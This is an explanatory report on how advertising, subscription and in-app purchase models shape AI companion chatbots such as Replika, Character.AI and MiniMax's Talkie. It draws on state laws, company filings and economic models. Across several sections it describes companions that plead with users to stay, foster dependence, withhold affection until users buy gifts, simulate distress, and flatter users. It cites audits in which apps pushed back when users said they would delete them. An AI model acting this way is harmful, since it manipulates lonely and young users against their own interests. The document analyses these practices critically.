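# How Platform Revenue Models Shape the Behaviour of AI Companion Chatbots

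## What is a companion chatbot, and who decides how it should behave?

A companion chatbot is built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user, not around a task. Well-known examples include Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. People use them for friendship, romance, mentoring, emotional support or role-play, and can often choose or write the character themselves, including its name, face, age and backstory. An exchange with a task assistant has served its purpose once the assistant has, for example, repaired a spreadsheet formula, whereas the conversation with a companion is itself the product and has no natural end.

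The idea is about half a century older than large language models. In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA. Although its best-known script simply turned users' sentences back on them as questions, in the manner of a psychotherapist, users confided in it. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a social chatbot. Luka released Replika in 2017, after the company's founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, opened to the public in 2022 and let users write the characters. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press history of the category, reports more than eighteen million user-made characters there. Meta, by contrast, is an incumbent platform, meaning a firm that already has a large user base and an established business before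 it adds companions. From 2023 it put AI personas into apps that people already used to talk to one another.

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five popular companion apps. The audit also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports lower figures in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), its analysis of a child-safety bill, with roughly half of teenagers using companions and 24% doing so at least weekly. All these numbers depend on what counts as a companion, which legislators have had to define for their own purposes.

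### Two legal definitions

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025, defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). To qualify, the system must do this in three ways: by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

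Replika counts as a companion chatbot under both states' definitions. Rauh and colleagues found that it had an elaborate memory feature, a long sign-up survey about the user's desires and mental health, and a "diary" in the character's voice, with some entries that seemed to encourage users to share more about themselves. These features come close to matching New York's three conditions. A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about card fees doesn't count, because both states exclude bots that firms use solely for customer service.

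ChatGPT is harder to classify. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it, with Google's Gemini, among general-purpose systems that can be companions, since many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's commentary on a second California statute that keeps the same definition, also concludes that a system can qualify without being designed for companionship. In New York, the maker of a general-purpose assistant has more grounds to dispute the label. It could argue that the product does not ask unprompted questions about feelings, or that the state exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. One product could therefore be a companion in California but not in New York. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*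 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) also describes California's definition as slightly broader, because it mentions neither stored history nor unprompted messages.

Other states define companion chatbots differently. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the twelve laws passed by September 2026 cover only bots with human-like features and lasting relationships, while five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation. New York has since broadened its own rules. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that, from January 2027, bars a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), keeps the Article 47 definition and adds a "covered AI companion",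 which is any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, a definition that covers nearly every chatbot on the market.

A broad definition of companion chatbots makes sense for protecting children, who can grow attached to a homework helper. A narrower definition is more useful for studying business models, because a firm that sells only companionship has to earn its money from the user's relationship with the chatbot.

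### What the product consists of

A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model writes its replies one token at a time. Companion makers give it a fixed name, a history and a memory of past conversations, none of which it has on its own.

The persona is the name, character, backstory and manner that the firm instructs or trains the chatbot to maintain. Much of it is typically in the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the software places before the conversation. The memory store is a record of earlier chats, including details such as the name of the user's sister or a job interview on Thursday. When the user sends a message, the software selects the entries that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the persona and the recent conversation. If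 the companion then asks how the interview went, it is using one of those entries. Many companions also send proactive messages, which are not replies to something the user has just written.

Rijo lists the human-like cues that a December 2024 court filing in Texas attributed to Character.AI: typing indicators, "um" and "uh", a voice with tone and inflection, and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. These cues make it easier to mistake the output for a person's, but they don't make answers more accurate.

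A companion chatbot's human-likeness comes from both the model and the interface that designers build around it. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-likeness across the five apps they studied. They traced 84 to content the model generated and 67 to the interface, and could not separate the two in the remaining 20. The most common kind implied that the character had feelings or desires. A firm that wanted a less human-like companion would have to change its screens and notifications as well as its model.

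### One message, four replies

An alignment target specifies the behaviour a developer is trying to get from a model and whose interests that behaviour is meant to serve. Suppose a companion chatbot is playing a lighthouse keeper, and close to midnight the user writes, "I should go to bed." A present-day model could produce any of the following four replies with equal ease.

| Possible reply | What it serves | Where success would show |
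|---|---|---|
| "Good night. Sleep well." | The user | In the user's sleep and the next day, which the app does not record |
| "Already? You never told me what your sister said." | The firm's usage figures | In messages and minutes that night |
| "Good night. I recorded you a bedtime story. Premium members can play it now." | The firm's sales | In purchases |
| "Off with you, then. I'll keep the lamp lit till the boats are in." | The persona's consistency | In users' ratings of how well the character holds together |

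The categories overlap in practice. If the firm had written a jealous lover instead of a lighthouse keeper, the second reply would also be consistent with the character, and the firm could attribute the pressure to stay to the persona. Linky, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, has a category for possessive and obsessive characters. The plain "good night" may also be profitable, if rested users come back and keep paying. A developer's aims are therefore hard to infer from a single reply and easier to infer from a pattern over thousands of conversations.

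The auditors did try a blunter goodbye, telling the apps they were about to unsubscribe and delete them. Most of the apps replied with sadness or prompted the user to re-engage and defend the decision. Quitting an app is different from signing off for the day, and the messages came at the end of a short scripted session, so the test shows that a new user can get such replies but not how often they occur.

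### Where a firm sets the target

Nobody at a companion company writes the answer to "I should go to bed." Staff influence it from a distance, and at several points.

Written policy shapes how a companion chatbot behaves, and might state whether it may discourage a user from leaving. Training data also matters, because a model trained on a great deal of romantic fiction has learned from many scenes in which lovers beg each other to stay. Preference training then adjusts the model towards replies that people rate higher. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score replies instead. If the raters favour warm answers that prolong the conversation, the chatbot becomes more likely to give them, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

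A well-known side effect of preference training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces it to this stage, where developers use human feedback to make models helpful. The June 2026 draft of the bill the committee was analysing added a commercial element, defining "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Flattery without that main purpose or effect would not have counted.

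The quickest way to change a companion's behaviour is to edit its system prompt. Adding a single line, such as an instruction never to be the first to end a conversation, can change how it behaves the same day, without retraining. Product features matter as much. For example, after a companion wishes the user good night, the app can send a notification ten minutes later that prompts the user to return.

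Finally, firms decide which version to launch, who can use it, and from what age. They often base these decisions on an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Whoever chooses which result to compare sets part of the target, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Decisions about how a companion chatbot behaves are spread across policy staff, raters, engineers, product managers and executives. People outside the firm also make some of them. A start-up that licenses its language model inherits another company's training choices, and on platforms with user-made characters, users write the personas. Firms can still influence the supply of these personas. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot reward users with in-app currency for creating characters, and for creating popular ones.

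### What the firm can measure

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days active. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 300 open it on 31 March, thirty-day retention is 30%. Churn is the share who leave in a given period, so a service that begins a month with 1,000 subscribers and loses 50 has a monthly churn of 5%. The main cost figure is inference cost, the computing cost of producing replies, which rises with every message a user sends.

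None of these numbers measures whether the companion helped the user. A firm cannot easily observe whether someone is less lonely, so it uses a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what it wants to know. The obvious example here is session length, used as a measure of user benefit. This proxy has some basis, since people tend to return to things that help them, but it does not distinguish forty extra minutes at one in the morning from forty minutes of good conversation after dinner. If the firm uses these figures to choose which version of a model to release, a version that keeps people up has an advantage.

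Researchers call a design a dark pattern when it steers users towards choices that benefit the firm at the users' expense. The definition that Rauh and colleagues adopt applies regardless of the designer's intent, so auditors do not have to establish it. Applying the definition still requires judgement, and the study's annotators disagreed about whether in-app currency for inviting friends, or a character's thanks after a purchase, was manipulation or ordinary selling.

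### What would count as evidence

Some companion makers earn money from advertising, and others from subscriptions or items sold inside the app. The question is whether, and how much, the source of the money affects which of the four bedtime replies a firm builds its companions to give.

Evidence of motive comes from company filings, internal documents and testimony about what a firm stood to gain and what its managers asked for. It can be vivid, but a manager who wanted longer sessions may never have got them. Evidence of mechanism shows how the business goal affected the model, for instance through a reward model trained on session length or an A/B test that a clingier version won.

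Observed behaviour is what users and auditors see on the screen. It is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the same behaviour can have different causes. If a chatbot replies sadly when a user says goodbye, the reply could come from a revenue target, from novels in the training data, or from a persona that the user wrote.

The remaining option is to compare firms. If companions funded by advertising behaved differently from those funded by subscriptions, with similar models and similar users, the revenue model would be a likely explanation. Clean comparisons are scarce because firms differ in many other ways and many have several sources of revenue. All five apps in the Dublin audit sell subscriptions and in-app currency, and one, HiWaifu, also plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

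## How do companion makers earn money, and what do their filings disclose?

Companion makers earn money from advertisers, from their users, or from a larger business that the companion supports, and many combine these sources. Filings can help show the mix, because listed firms must publish their revenue and can face legal penalties for false figures. But many companion makers are private. Among the listed ones, Meta and the Chinese company MiniMax disclose very different amounts about their companions.

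### Who pays

An app can show advertisements around or inside its chats, as HiWaifu does with its full-screen videos. App makers often pass the advertising slot to a mediation platform, which offers it to several advertising networks. They earn a small amount when a user views or clicks the advertisement. A firm can also keep advertisements out of the chat and use what people say there to choose the ones they see elsewhere, as Meta does with conversations with its AI.

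A subscription charges a fixed price, usually monthly, however much the user talks. According to Sacra, a research firm, MiniMax's consumer apps are free with advertisements, and a $9.99 monthly subscription removes them and allows unlimited messages. *AI Roleplay Chat*, an article by the consultancy ChoZan, describes a similar arrangement at Character.AI, where subscribers see no advertisements and get faster replies. Advertisements in such apps can earn money both from advertisers and from users who pay to stop seeing them.

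Other purchases rise with use. People buy credits and spend them on virtual items, which on MiniMax's companion app Talkie include "card pulls", or draws for collectible character cards. ChoZan says that card pulls and a currency available only during special events bring users back every day. MiniMax counts the price of a consumable item as revenue when the user consumes it. It spreads the price of a lasting item over the time it expects a paying user to stay, so its accountants must estimate something very close to churn.

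Some companions are free because they support another business. Meta's AI characters give people another reason to open apps that already carry advertising. Snap offers the chatbot My AI inside Snapchat, where the company sells advertising and a subscription called Snapchat+. xAI has put companions in its Grok app, for which it also sells subscriptions. A companion maker can also license its technology to another company, as Character.AI did in 2024 when Google licensed its models and hired back its two founders.

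### What the published figures cover

Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 to $200.97 billion, according to The Desk's *Facebook parent Meta earns $201 billion in 2025* (2026). Nearly all of it came from advertising. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%. These figures are for the whole company.

MiniMax published much narrower figures in the draft prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing. The draft reports revenue from MiniMax's two companion apps, Talkie for international users and Xingye for China, separately from that of its other products.

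| Company and companion | Who pays | Price to the user | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, AI characters | Advertisers, across all its apps | Free | $64.6 billion in July–September 2026, for the whole company (Meta) |
| MiniMax, Talkie and Xingye | Advertisers, subscribers and buyers of credits | Free with advertisements, or $9.99 a month (Sacra) | $18.8 million in January–September 2025, for the two apps (MiniMax) |
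| Character.AI | Advertisers, subscribers and, through the 2024 licence, Google | Free with advertisements, or a subscription | No public accounts |
| Luka, Replika | Subscribers and buyers of in-app currency | Free basic version, or a subscription | No public accounts |

### Talkie and Xingye

The MiniMax draft is especially useful because it divides the two apps' revenue by source.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sept 2024 | Jan–Sept 2025 |
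|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0 | $14.6m | $9.9m | $11.2m |
| Subscriptions | $0.6m | $4.0m | $2.9m | $6.6m |
| Credits | $0.2m | $0.9m | $0.7m | $1.0m |
| Total | $0.8m | $19.5m | $13.5m | $18.8m |
| Advertising as a share of the total | 0% | 75% | 73% | 60% |
| Average monthly users | 2.9m | 14.7m | 12.4m | 20.1m |
| Users who paid at least once | 0.12m | 0.59m | 0.49m | 1.39m |

In 2023, the apps earned all their revenue from user payments. Advertising made up three quarters of revenue in 2024. Advertising's share then fell to 60% in the first nine months of 2025, as subscription revenue more than doubled from the same months of 2024.

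A researcher with saved conversations from each period could check whether the characters' behaviour changed. This would avoid some of the problems of comparing different companies, but it would not isolate the effect of advertising, because MiniMax released several new language models over the same years and the number of monthly users grew fivefold between 2023 and 2024.

Much of the advertising money probably came through a single intermediary. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) discloses that an unnamed "Customer A" paid the company $9.4 million in 2024. MiniMax earned only $8.7 million that year from all its business customers for access to its models and related services, and individual users spent only a few dollars each, so Customer A must have been paying at least partly for advertising. If the whole sum was for advertising, Customer A accounted for about 65% of the apps' advertising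 revenue.

Advertising revenue per average monthly user was about 56 cents for the first nine months of 2025, or 6 cents a month, down from 80 cents in the same period of 2024. The drop could reflect cheaper advertising markets, fewer advertisements, or more people paying to remove them. Paying users spent an average of about $5.40 in the first nine months of 2025, nearly ten times the advertising revenue per monthly user. Their average spending was little more than half the price Sacra gives for a one-month subscription, so many of them must have bought something cheaper.

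### The cost of conversation

In the financial section of the same draft, MiniMax reports that inference made up 97% of its cost of sales in 2024. Cost of sales covers the direct cost of delivering its services, including app-store commissions, but not the cost of training models or attracting users.

MiniMax's consumer products cost $23.6 million to deliver in 2024 and brought in $21.8 million in revenue, a gross margin of minus 8.1%. Talkie and Xingye made up 89% of that revenue, so the loss mostly reflects the companion business. The margin on consumer products rose to 4.7% in the first nine months of 2025, but by then the video generator Hailuo AI supplied almost half the revenue, and the draft filing does not give a margin for companions alone. The gross margin on business customers, who pay according to how much they use the models, was much higher, at 69.4%.

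MiniMax also spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, nearly three times its total revenue. That was about 81 cents for each new user of its consumer products, counting registered accounts and newly activated devices. Talkie and Xingye earned about 23 cents that year for each new user they gained.

By September 2025 the two apps had 147 million users on MiniMax's cumulative count, but they averaged only 20 million active users a month that year. The gap suggests that most people who tried the apps stopped using them, although the cumulative count will include some people more than once, for instance because they changed phones.

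MiniMax cut its promotion spending in 2025 and attributed the change to organic growth and user referrals. A firm that spends less on recruiting users depends more on existing users staying and inviting others.

### How many users pay?

Articles about companion apps often give a conversion rate, the share of users who become paying customers. The rate depends heavily on which users the author counts. MiniMax reports 1.39 million paying users for Talkie and Xingye in the first nine months of 2025. That equals 6.9% of the apps' average monthly users, or 0.9% of everyone who had ever used them.

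Neither figure shows what share of the people who used the apps during those nine months paid. The number of payers covers the whole period, but the number of monthly users is a monthly average, and the cumulative total includes people who left in 2023 or 2024.

The figures still give an upper limit on the share of users who paid. The apps gained 51 million new users over the nine months, each of whom used them at least once in that time. Payers equal 2.7% of that number, and their share of all users must be lower because the total also includes people who joined earlier. More than 97% of the people who used the apps in those months therefore paid nothing, and could bring in money only by seeing advertisements or attracting others.

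Secondary sources can also quote a correct figure but misstate what it covers. ChoZan states that MiniMax's revenue from consumer subscriptions rose by 143% in 2025. MiniMax's annual report gives that growth rate, 143.4%, for all consumer products, including advertising on Talkie and sales of AI video, and does not give one for companion subscriptions.

### Meta's companions inside Meta's accounts

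Meta does not publish revenue for its AI characters, and its main business is so large that even a very successful companion would not be noticeable in the company's total revenue. If companions had raised Meta's 2025 revenue by 0.1%, they would have added about $200 million, ten times what MiniMax's Talkie and Xingye apps earned in 2024. An outsider could not separate that amount from the rest of Meta's 22% revenue growth that year.

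A companion's effect on revenue would also be spread across the advertising business. It could keep people in an app longer, so that they see more advertisements, or provide information that makes each advertisement worth more. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that the number of advertisements Meta showed and their prices both rose in the third quarter of 2026. Many things affect those figures, including the wider economy and improvements in Meta's advertising systems, so they are not evidence that companions contributed.

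The costs are equally hard to separate. Meta's costs rose by 68% in that quarter and its operating income fell by 37%, to $13.0 billion. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) attributed the pressure on profit to legal settlements and AI spending, and reported that capital expenditure had nearly doubled in a year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the results announcement that "our investments are paying off". Readers cannot test that claim for companions from the published totals, which combine companions with the feeds, the advertising systems and everything else Meta uses AI for.

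### How the companies describe engagement

Both companies link engagement to revenue in documents for investors. In the cautionary statement attached to its 2025 results, Meta (2026) lists "our ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels", followed by "our reliance on advertising revenue", among the factors that could affect its business. In the equivalent statement for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) lists government actions that could "impair our ability to sell advertising in certain countries".

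Risk warnings in company filings are weak evidence about any particular product. American law gives companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over their forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings, which encourages them to list every risk they can think of. The risk factors in Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter fill about 37 pages. A warning about engagement confirms that Meta's revenue depends on people using its apps, but it doesn't establish that anyone built a chatbot to keep them there.

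MiniMax's wording relates more directly to companions, because its draft prospectus recorded advertising revenue only for Talkie and Xingye. The company expects that revenue to keep contributing as its "user base and engagement levels expand". Its annual report attributes the growth of consumer revenue in 2025 to "higher user engagement and increased user willingness to pay", and to the spread of products such as Hailuo AI. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), MiniMax again lists engagement first among the reasons consumer revenue doubled to $42.6 million.

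These statements are good evidence that MiniMax's management sees engagement as a way to make money, but weaker evidence about which kind of engagement matters. "Engagement" could mean people opening Talkie more often, staying longer, or making more videos with Hailuo AI, and each would influence the design of a companion differently.

In the summary of its draft filing, MiniMax lists five risks as the most significant: continuing losses, competition, intellectual property claims, flaws in its models or misuse of them, and the need for heavy research spending. The summary does not name emotional dependence on a character, although this could fall under misuse. Its account of legal proceedings concerns a lawsuit by American film studios, which accuse Hailuo AI of copying their characters.

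### What investors are not told

MiniMax last published a breakdown of its companion revenue in its listing documents. Its 2025 annual report and 2026 interim results combine revenue from Talkie, Xingye, Hailuo AI and its other consumer products into one figure, and don't separate advertising from payments. The latest public figure for advertising's share of Talkie and Xingye revenue is therefore 60%, for January to September 2025.

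MiniMax reports its business as a single segment because, it states, management reviews the group as a whole. Accounting rules allow this, since they generally require listed companies to report separately only on the parts of the business that their managers review separately. The share of revenue from its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, fell from 64% in 2024 to 35% in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, all its consumer products, including these apps, made up 37%.

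The remaining figures are fairly reliable. Ernst & Young audited the 2025 annual accounts and reviewed the interim ones, which is a lighter check. The draft prospectus is marked as incomplete and subject to change, but its totals for 2024 match those in the audited report. However, the companies choose what to count. The operating data in the prospectus summary cover users, payers and spending, but omit messages sent, minutes spent and retention, which a product team would be most likely to watch when comparing two versions of a companion.

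Filings also disclose little about what a company trained its model to do. In its annual report, MiniMax names M2-her as the language model behind Talkie and Xingye and describes its purpose as "more natural and personalized conversational experiences". This description doesn't specify what the company rewarded during training, or what results a new version had to achieve before it replaced the old one.

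The report adds that M2-her ranked first in the world in a test of 100-turn conversations. MiniMax does not explain how the test scored replies, so a high score might mean that a character remembers what the user said eighty messages earlier, or that people find its replies hard to stop reading.

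## Why would the source of revenue change the behaviour a firm wants?

A firm that sells advertising can earn more from a user who chats for an hour than from one who chats for ten minutes. A firm that charges a fixed monthly fee earns the same from both, and pays more in inference costs for the longer chat. But it needs its users to renew, and people may renew a companion subscription because the companion is good for them or because they cannot bear to lose it. The argument that subscriptions lead to healthier chatbots is therefore weaker for companions than for general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An opinion column in The Japan Times (2025) made that argument about general assistants, whose subscribers pay about $20 a month for products "designed to provide maximum utility".

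### The profit from one user

A firm's profit from a user depends on how much the user brings in each month and how many months the user stays:

> Advertising profit = net margin per minute × minutes per month × expected months
>
> Subscription profit = (monthly price − monthly inference cost) × expected months
>
> Expected months = 1 ÷ monthly churn

If 8% of users leave each month, the average user stays for 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 months. This assumes that new and long-standing users leave at the same rate. New users usually leave faster, but the formula is good enough for comparing policies.

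In this example, with illustrative numbers, advertisements earn $0.001 a minute after costs, a subscription costs $10 a month, and inference costs $0.001 a minute. The firm is deciding how its lighthouse keeper character should behave. Under policy A, the character lets users leave when they want to. Under policy B, it clings, with replies like "Already? You never told me what your sister said." Under policy C, it fosters dependence, for instance by encouraging the user over several months to bring every worry to it and none to friends.

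| Policy | Minutes a day | Monthly churn | Expected months | Profit per user from advertising | Profit per user from a subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lets users go | 20 | 8% | 12.5 | $7.50 | $117.50 |
| B: clings | 30 | 10% | 10 | $9.00 | $91.00 |
| C: fosters dependence | 30 | 4% | 25 | $22.50 | $227.50 |

Policy A produces 600 minutes of chat in a 30-day month. For 12.5 months, the advertising firm earns $0.60 a month and the subscription firm earns $9.40 a month ($10 minus $0.60).

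Clinging raises minutes of use by half and the churn rate by a quarter, so the advertising firm gains $1.50 per user and the subscription firm loses $26.50. The advertising firm would profit from clinging as long as churn stayed below 12%. The subscription firm would profit only if clinging pushed churn below about 7.7%, which would mean that it made people stay longer.

Inference costs explain little of the difference. If computing were free, the subscription firm would still earn $125 per user by letting people go and $100 by clinging. Letting people go earns more only if clinging drives them away. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) gives some reason to think it does, describing many companion apps as having sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but high long-run churn. That combination fits policy B, although the long sessions may not be why people leave.

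Both firms prefer dependence by a wide margin. The subscription firm would earn more from policy C than from policy A even if dependent users chatted for nearly three hours a day. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, describes how attachment gives a company a hold over its users. The user is emotionally invested, but the company controls access to the character, its memory and the model behind it. Such a user is also less likely to leave if the price rises.

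The subscription figures are much higher than the advertising ones because they count only people who pay, who were a small minority on MiniMax's apps. A subscription firm also needs to convert free users, which gives it its own reason to want a clingy chatbot. If clinging persuaded 30% more of them to subscribe, the new subscriptions would make up for the higher churn. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist users' attempts to leave, reports that users ran into limits on dialogue, which it treats as a way to charge for interaction. A plea to stay could be profitable just before a user's free messages run out, even if it would annoy a subscriber.

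### Affection for sale

In-app purchases tie revenue to particular moments in the relationship. Suppose the lighthouse keeper is warm to everyone, and users spend $2 a month on gifts and otherwise behave as under policy A. The firm earns ($2 − $0.60) × 12.5 months, or $17.50 per user. Now suppose the character is curt until the user sends a gift, which raises spending to $5 a month and monthly churn to 15%. Users stay little more than half as long, but the firm earns about $29 from each.

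Withholding affection is profitable as long as the extra spending it prompts exceeds the revenue lost from users who leave because of it. It works only on users who already care what the character thinks of them, so the firm has to build that attachment first.

Rauh and colleagues recorded milder designs in their audit. Replika displays the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar expresses positive sentiments when the user buys something for it. Three of the five apps have relationship levels, which Paradot's users climb by earning "relationship points". Thanking buyers is much milder than snubbing everyone else, but a firm could move gradually from one to the other by making replies to non-buyers a little cooler.

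Firms can also limit how much a character remembers. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a critical study of companion platforms, lists memory among the things Character.AI sells. Better memory costs money to provide, so charging for it is not manipulative in itself. But the upgrade becomes harder to refuse once the character has started to forget things that matter to the user.

### What session length can't show

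A companion that greatly helped its users might also be used for 30 minutes a day and have 4% churn, just like one that made them dependent, and the firm would earn the same from either.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can mistake time spent for happiness even without a profit motive. The platform in its model wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self, which carries on whenever the latest item appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app and takes back control when the impulse fades. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

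Their model follows a stream of posts or videos, but the items could also be a companion's replies. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

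A session begins with the items that the user wants, which number 1/(1 − *q*) on average. It continues with p/(1 − *p*) items that the user doesn't want but consumes anyway. The expected length and benefit of a session are therefore:

> Length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
>
> Benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

When *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and there is no moreishness, the user reads ten replies and gets a benefit of 5. If the firm raises *p* to 0.8, the session grows to 14 replies but the benefit falls to 1. If the firm instead makes the conversation good enough for the user to want 14 replies, the usage data still show 14 replies, but the benefit is 7.

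If *p* rises above about 0.83, a visit does the user more harm than good, and the reflective self stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". Below that threshold, each increase in moreishness looks like an improvement in the data. A subscription firm with no financial interest in long sessions could therefore still end up with a clingy companion because its product team used session length to choose between versions.

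The model assumes that items are independent draws from an unchanging pool and that past use doesn't affect later enjoyment. Neither assumption holds for companions. Their replies depend on what the user has already told them, and the most gripping reply can come just as the user tries to leave. Heavy use may also lower *W*, because a user who has stopped calling friends has less to go back to.

The model assumes that users can leave without difficulty, which may be its least realistic assumption for AI companions. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that manipulative apps make leaving harder by simulating distress in the character. Users then feel a need to look after the character as well as their own attachment to it. Some would stay in a relationship that no longer benefited them, and the firm would never see the sudden departures that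 the model predicts.

### Competition for the user's evening

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model competition between profit-seeking platforms that are free to use and earn revenue from attention. They define an addictive feature as one that makes a service less attractive to join but makes each further minute more tempting to those who have joined. Each platform chooses how addictive to be, and a user who can see those choices decides which platforms to join and how to divide a limited amount of time among them.

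Competition can make such platforms more addictive. If a user would give all their spare time to a single platform anyway, that platform gains nothing by becoming more addictive. With two platforms, each can take time from the other, so both become more addictive. The effect reverses when users have plenty of spare time, because a single platform then becomes more addictive to take up more of it, while a user with two to choose from can refuse the more addictive one.

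Ichihashi and Kim then let the platforms charge a price that does not depend on time spent. Addictiveness falls to zero, because platforms no longer earn money from extra minutes and can charge more for a better service. Yet users can end up worse off than with free, addictive platforms. In an example using one of the paper's utility functions, there are two platforms and two units of attention. The two paid services are worth 1.26 to the user in total, but the platforms charge 0.80 for them, leaving 0.47 after rounding. The two free services are worth only 0.77, but the user keeps all of it. Ichihashi and Kim prove that the free services leave the user better off whenever there are at least two platforms and total attention is fixed.

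This result weakens the general case for subscriptions, but the model fits companions poorly. In the model, the user joins and pays only once, so a firm gains nothing from making renewal hard to refuse. The finding that paid platforms choose zero addictiveness therefore applies to clinging but does not rule out policy C. It also does not cover credits, because revenue from credits rises with use.

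The model also assumes that users can predict how a product will affect them. In the version with habit formation, people foresee that they will get hooked and may stay away to protect themselves. But someone who downloads a companion chatbot after a bad week may have no idea how they will feel about it in three months.

### Weighing today's revenue against tomorrow's

A firm that can earn money from both advertisements and subscriptions has to decide when to use each. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, modelled this choice for AI search tools and assistants. Each time a free user sends a query, the firm either includes an advertisement in the reply or leaves it out. Good experiences with ad-free replies build up until the user subscribes, while repeated advertisements make the user more likely to leave. The best policy is a cutoff rule,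 under which the firm includes the advertisement only if

> *R* × *P* ≥ *β* × (*F*<sub>free</sub> − *F*<sub>ad</sub>)

Here *R* is the advertising revenue if the user reads the reply, *P* is the chance that they do, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to the future. The two *F* terms are the user's expected future value to the firm after an ad-free reply and after one with an advertisement.

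Under this rule, firms show fewer advertisements when they are more patient or have stronger rivals. In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, always showing advertisements brought in money early but left the firm with fewer active users and fewer subscribers.

The same reasoning applies when a companion pleads with a user to stay. Suppose one plea keeps the user talking for ten more minutes. In the earlier example, those minutes earn the advertising firm one cent, and a user who is free to leave is worth $7.50. The plea is profitable if it raises the chance that the user leaves for good by less than about 1 in 750. For the subscription firm, the ten minutes cost one cent, so the plea loses money unless it makes the user more likely to stay subscribed.

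Zhang and colleagues' main model treats subscriptions as permanent, although they report that their main argument still holds when subscribers can leave. Subscribers may switch to a cheaper plan as well as to a rival. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,063 participants, in which adding one ad-supported plan to an AI search service encouraged free users to upgrade but also led paying subscribers to downgrade. Adding a second ad-supported plan reduced the losses among subscribers.

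The assumption that advertisements drive people away may also be wrong. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the advertisements raised the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%, and the effect on engagement was still small after nineteen weeks. If companion users are equally tolerant, a firm gives up little future revenue by showing them advertisements, and the cutoff rule favours showing them much more often. However, people may object more to an advertisement during a conversation about their divorce than to one in a feed.

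Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also simulated a Facebook funded by subscriptions. The advertising version earned at least as much and left users better off, mainly because people mind paying much more than they mind seeing advertisements. Because the simulation holds the quality of the content constant, it is good evidence about advertising as a way to charge for a given product, but it cannot show whether advertising leads a firm to build a clingier one.

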